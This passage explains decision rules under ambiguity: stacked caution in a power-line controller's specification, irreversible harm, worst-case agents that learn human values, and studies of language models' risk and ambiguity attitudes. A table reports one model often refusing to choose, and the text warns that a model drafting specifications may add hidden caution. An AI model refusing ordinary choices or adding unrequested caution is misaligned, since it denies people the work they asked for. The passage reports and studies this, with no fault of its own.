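Even if people's aversion to ambiguity should count, the specification may already include it. Suppose experts put the chance of a surge between 0.1 and 0.38, the harm limit is 0.015, and the controller uses the Hurwicz rule with α = 0.6. An engineer then raises the upper bound to 0.5 to be safe, a regulator lowers the harm limit to 0.008, and a designer switches to the worst-case rule because customers dislike ambiguity.

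| Change | Interval for $p$ | Harm limit | Rule | Full load's worst-case P(harm) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 to 0.38 | 0.015 | Hurwicz | 0.0076 | Full load |
| Wider set only | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.015 | Hurwicz | 0.01 | Full load |
| Stricter limit only | 0.1 to 0.38 | 0.008 | Hurwicz | 0.0076 | Full load |
| More averse rule only | 0.1 to 0.38 | 0.015 | Worst-case | 0.0076 | Full load |
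| All three | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.008 | Worst-case | 0.01 | Shutdown |

Each change alone leaves the line at full load, but together they shut it down. Yet Full load has a higher expected payoff than Shutdown at every surge probability the experts considered possible, and it meets even the stricter limit at all of them. None of the three people chose Shutdown, and no decision rule used here would have chosen it given the experts' own interval and either limit. By the earlier measure of conservatism, the controller gives up 30 units if $p$ is 0.1.

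The wider interval may be justified if the experts' past ranges have been too narrow. In that case it corrects a known error and adds no caution. An engineer should therefore record the reason for each adjustment, and rerun the controller with each one removed.

Residents can also count their aversion to ambiguity twice without realising it. Suppose they would accept a harm probability of 0.008 if they knew it exactly, but ask for a limit of 0.005 because they distrust the estimates. The verifier then applies this limit to the highest probability in the set, 0.0076, and rejects Full load. The lower limit allows for poor evidence that the set already accounted for.

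### Irreversible harm

There is a better case for several layers of caution when a mistake cannot be undone. Suppose that in 2 per cent of surges at full load the line is lost for good, along with future earnings worth 5,000. The expected payoff of Full load is then

$$100(1-p) - 0.02 \times 5000\,p = 100 - 200p,$$

so Shutdown becomes the better choice once $p$ exceeds 0.2, instead of 0.4. A controller that was certain of $p = 0.24$ would shut the line down without any aversion to ambiguity. On the experts' interval, a Hurwicz controller would do so at any α above about 0.36.

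This handles irreversibility through the payoffs, which works only if someone can assign a value to the loss. The harm limit has to protect against deaths, and against damage that nobody can value. The limit and the set of distributions may each be wrong, and a margin in one can protect people from an error in the other. Too much caution is often easier to correct than too little, because an operator can count surges while the line is shut and relax the specification later, but cannot restore what an accident has destroyed.

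That is a reason for stricter limits on irreversible harms, but not for an ambiguity-averse rule for every ordinary gain and loss. Inaction can also cause irreversible harm, for example if a hospital loses power. The designer should therefore decide how much extra protection each irreversible harm deserves and check the combined effect, as in the table.

### Learned values in a worst-case agent

An AI might learn what people value from their choices and then apply the worst-case rule to those values. Suppose an operator with α = 0.75 finds Full load as good as a sure 60 on the original interval of 0.1 to 0.5. A system that assumes the operator maximises expected utility at $p = 0.3$ will infer that the operator's utility function is curved. If a payoff of 0 has utility 0 and a payoff of 100 has utility 1, then 60 must have utility 0.7.

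Now the system applies the worst-case rule. At $p = 0.5$, Full load has an expected utility of 0.5, which is the utility of a certain payoff of 43 if utility rises evenly between payoffs of 0 and 60. The system would therefore give up Full load for 43. The operator would have required 60, and the worst-case rule applied to the original payoffs would have given 50. The system's figure is lower than both because it wrongly treats the operator's aversion to ambiguity as an aversion to risk, and then adds its own aversion to ambiguity.

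Participants in an online discussion of infra-Bayesianism raised a more general version of this problem. One asked whether an infra-Bayesian agent should treat human values as an unknown part of its environment, and so assume the worst about them that the evidence allows. Another replied that the utility function needed to produce a good policy depends on how the agent makes decisions. With worst-case reasoning, the right utilities may look strange to people, which is a serious drawback if people must review what the AI has learned. The first participant also found the pessimism unlike ordinary human reasoning, which allows that events beyond one's control may turn out well or badly.

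The first participant also wondered whether such an agent would have any reason to learn more about human values. It would if a reliable answer raised the payoff it could guarantee, as perfect information did in the earlier example of two acts with opposite payoffs. A designer can also limit the agent's pessimism by putting prior weights on hypotheses about what people value, if those weights have a better basis than weights on the weather did.

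### Ambiguity attitudes of language models

Language models may help to write specifications, and their own answers can be ambiguity-averse. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested several families of models on classic questions from psychology. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B all gave the human-like, ambiguity-averse answer every time. Telling the models to act as rational investors who use expected utility made their answers to the whole set of questions only modestly more rational.

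A model can be risk-neutral when the odds are known and still avoid gambles with unknown odds. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, followed expected value closely on gambles with known probabilities, but its aversion to ambiguity was nearly complete when it chose between a known even chance and an unknown mix. Prompting the model to express sadness increased this aversion, while adding a "sadness" signal to its internal activations reduced it. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which tests GPT-4o and Claude on Ellsberg-type gambles, reports that its statistical model cannot separate an attitude to ambiguity from distorted beliefs or noise.

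These results come from older or small models. Studies of newer ones have concentrated on known odds:

| Study | Models | Result with known odds |
|---|---|---|
| Mikaelson and colleagues | OpenAI models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6 | Recent full-size models are close to risk-neutral |
| Mikaelson and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 | More risk-averse; Opus 5.5 often refuses to choose |
| Buchanan and Foster | Twelve models from several laboratories | All risk-averse, to different degrees |

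The last result need not conflict with the first. Buchanan and Foster required each model to answer with a single token (the unit of text a model produces at each step), which left no room for written reasoning. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models and found that those trained to reason came close to maximising expected payoff, while conversational models were more sensitive to the framing and order of the options.

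The case of Qwen3-4B shows that neutrality towards known odds is weak evidence about how a new model will treat a credal set. The attitude we measure may also depend on how the question is presented. Mikaelson and colleagues asked models to choose between sure amounts and an even chance of 20 tokens (units of reward in a game). Claude Opus 5's point of indifference differed by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the sure amounts all together or one at a time, but GPT-5.6 Sol's was the same either way.

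If many engineers use the same model to draft specifications, its attitude to ambiguity could affect many power lines at once. The engineers do not have to accept the model's default. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open model to match chosen levels of risk tolerance with high precision, but the same training may not set a model's attitude to ambiguity.

An engineer can test a model for hidden caution before using its advice by asking it to recommend a harm limit twice, once when the surge probability is known to be 0.38 and once when it is only known to lie between 0.1 and 0.38. The verifier will test the act at 0.38 in both cases, so the two limits should be the same. If the second is stricter, the model has added an allowance for ambiguity on top of the one already in the credal set.
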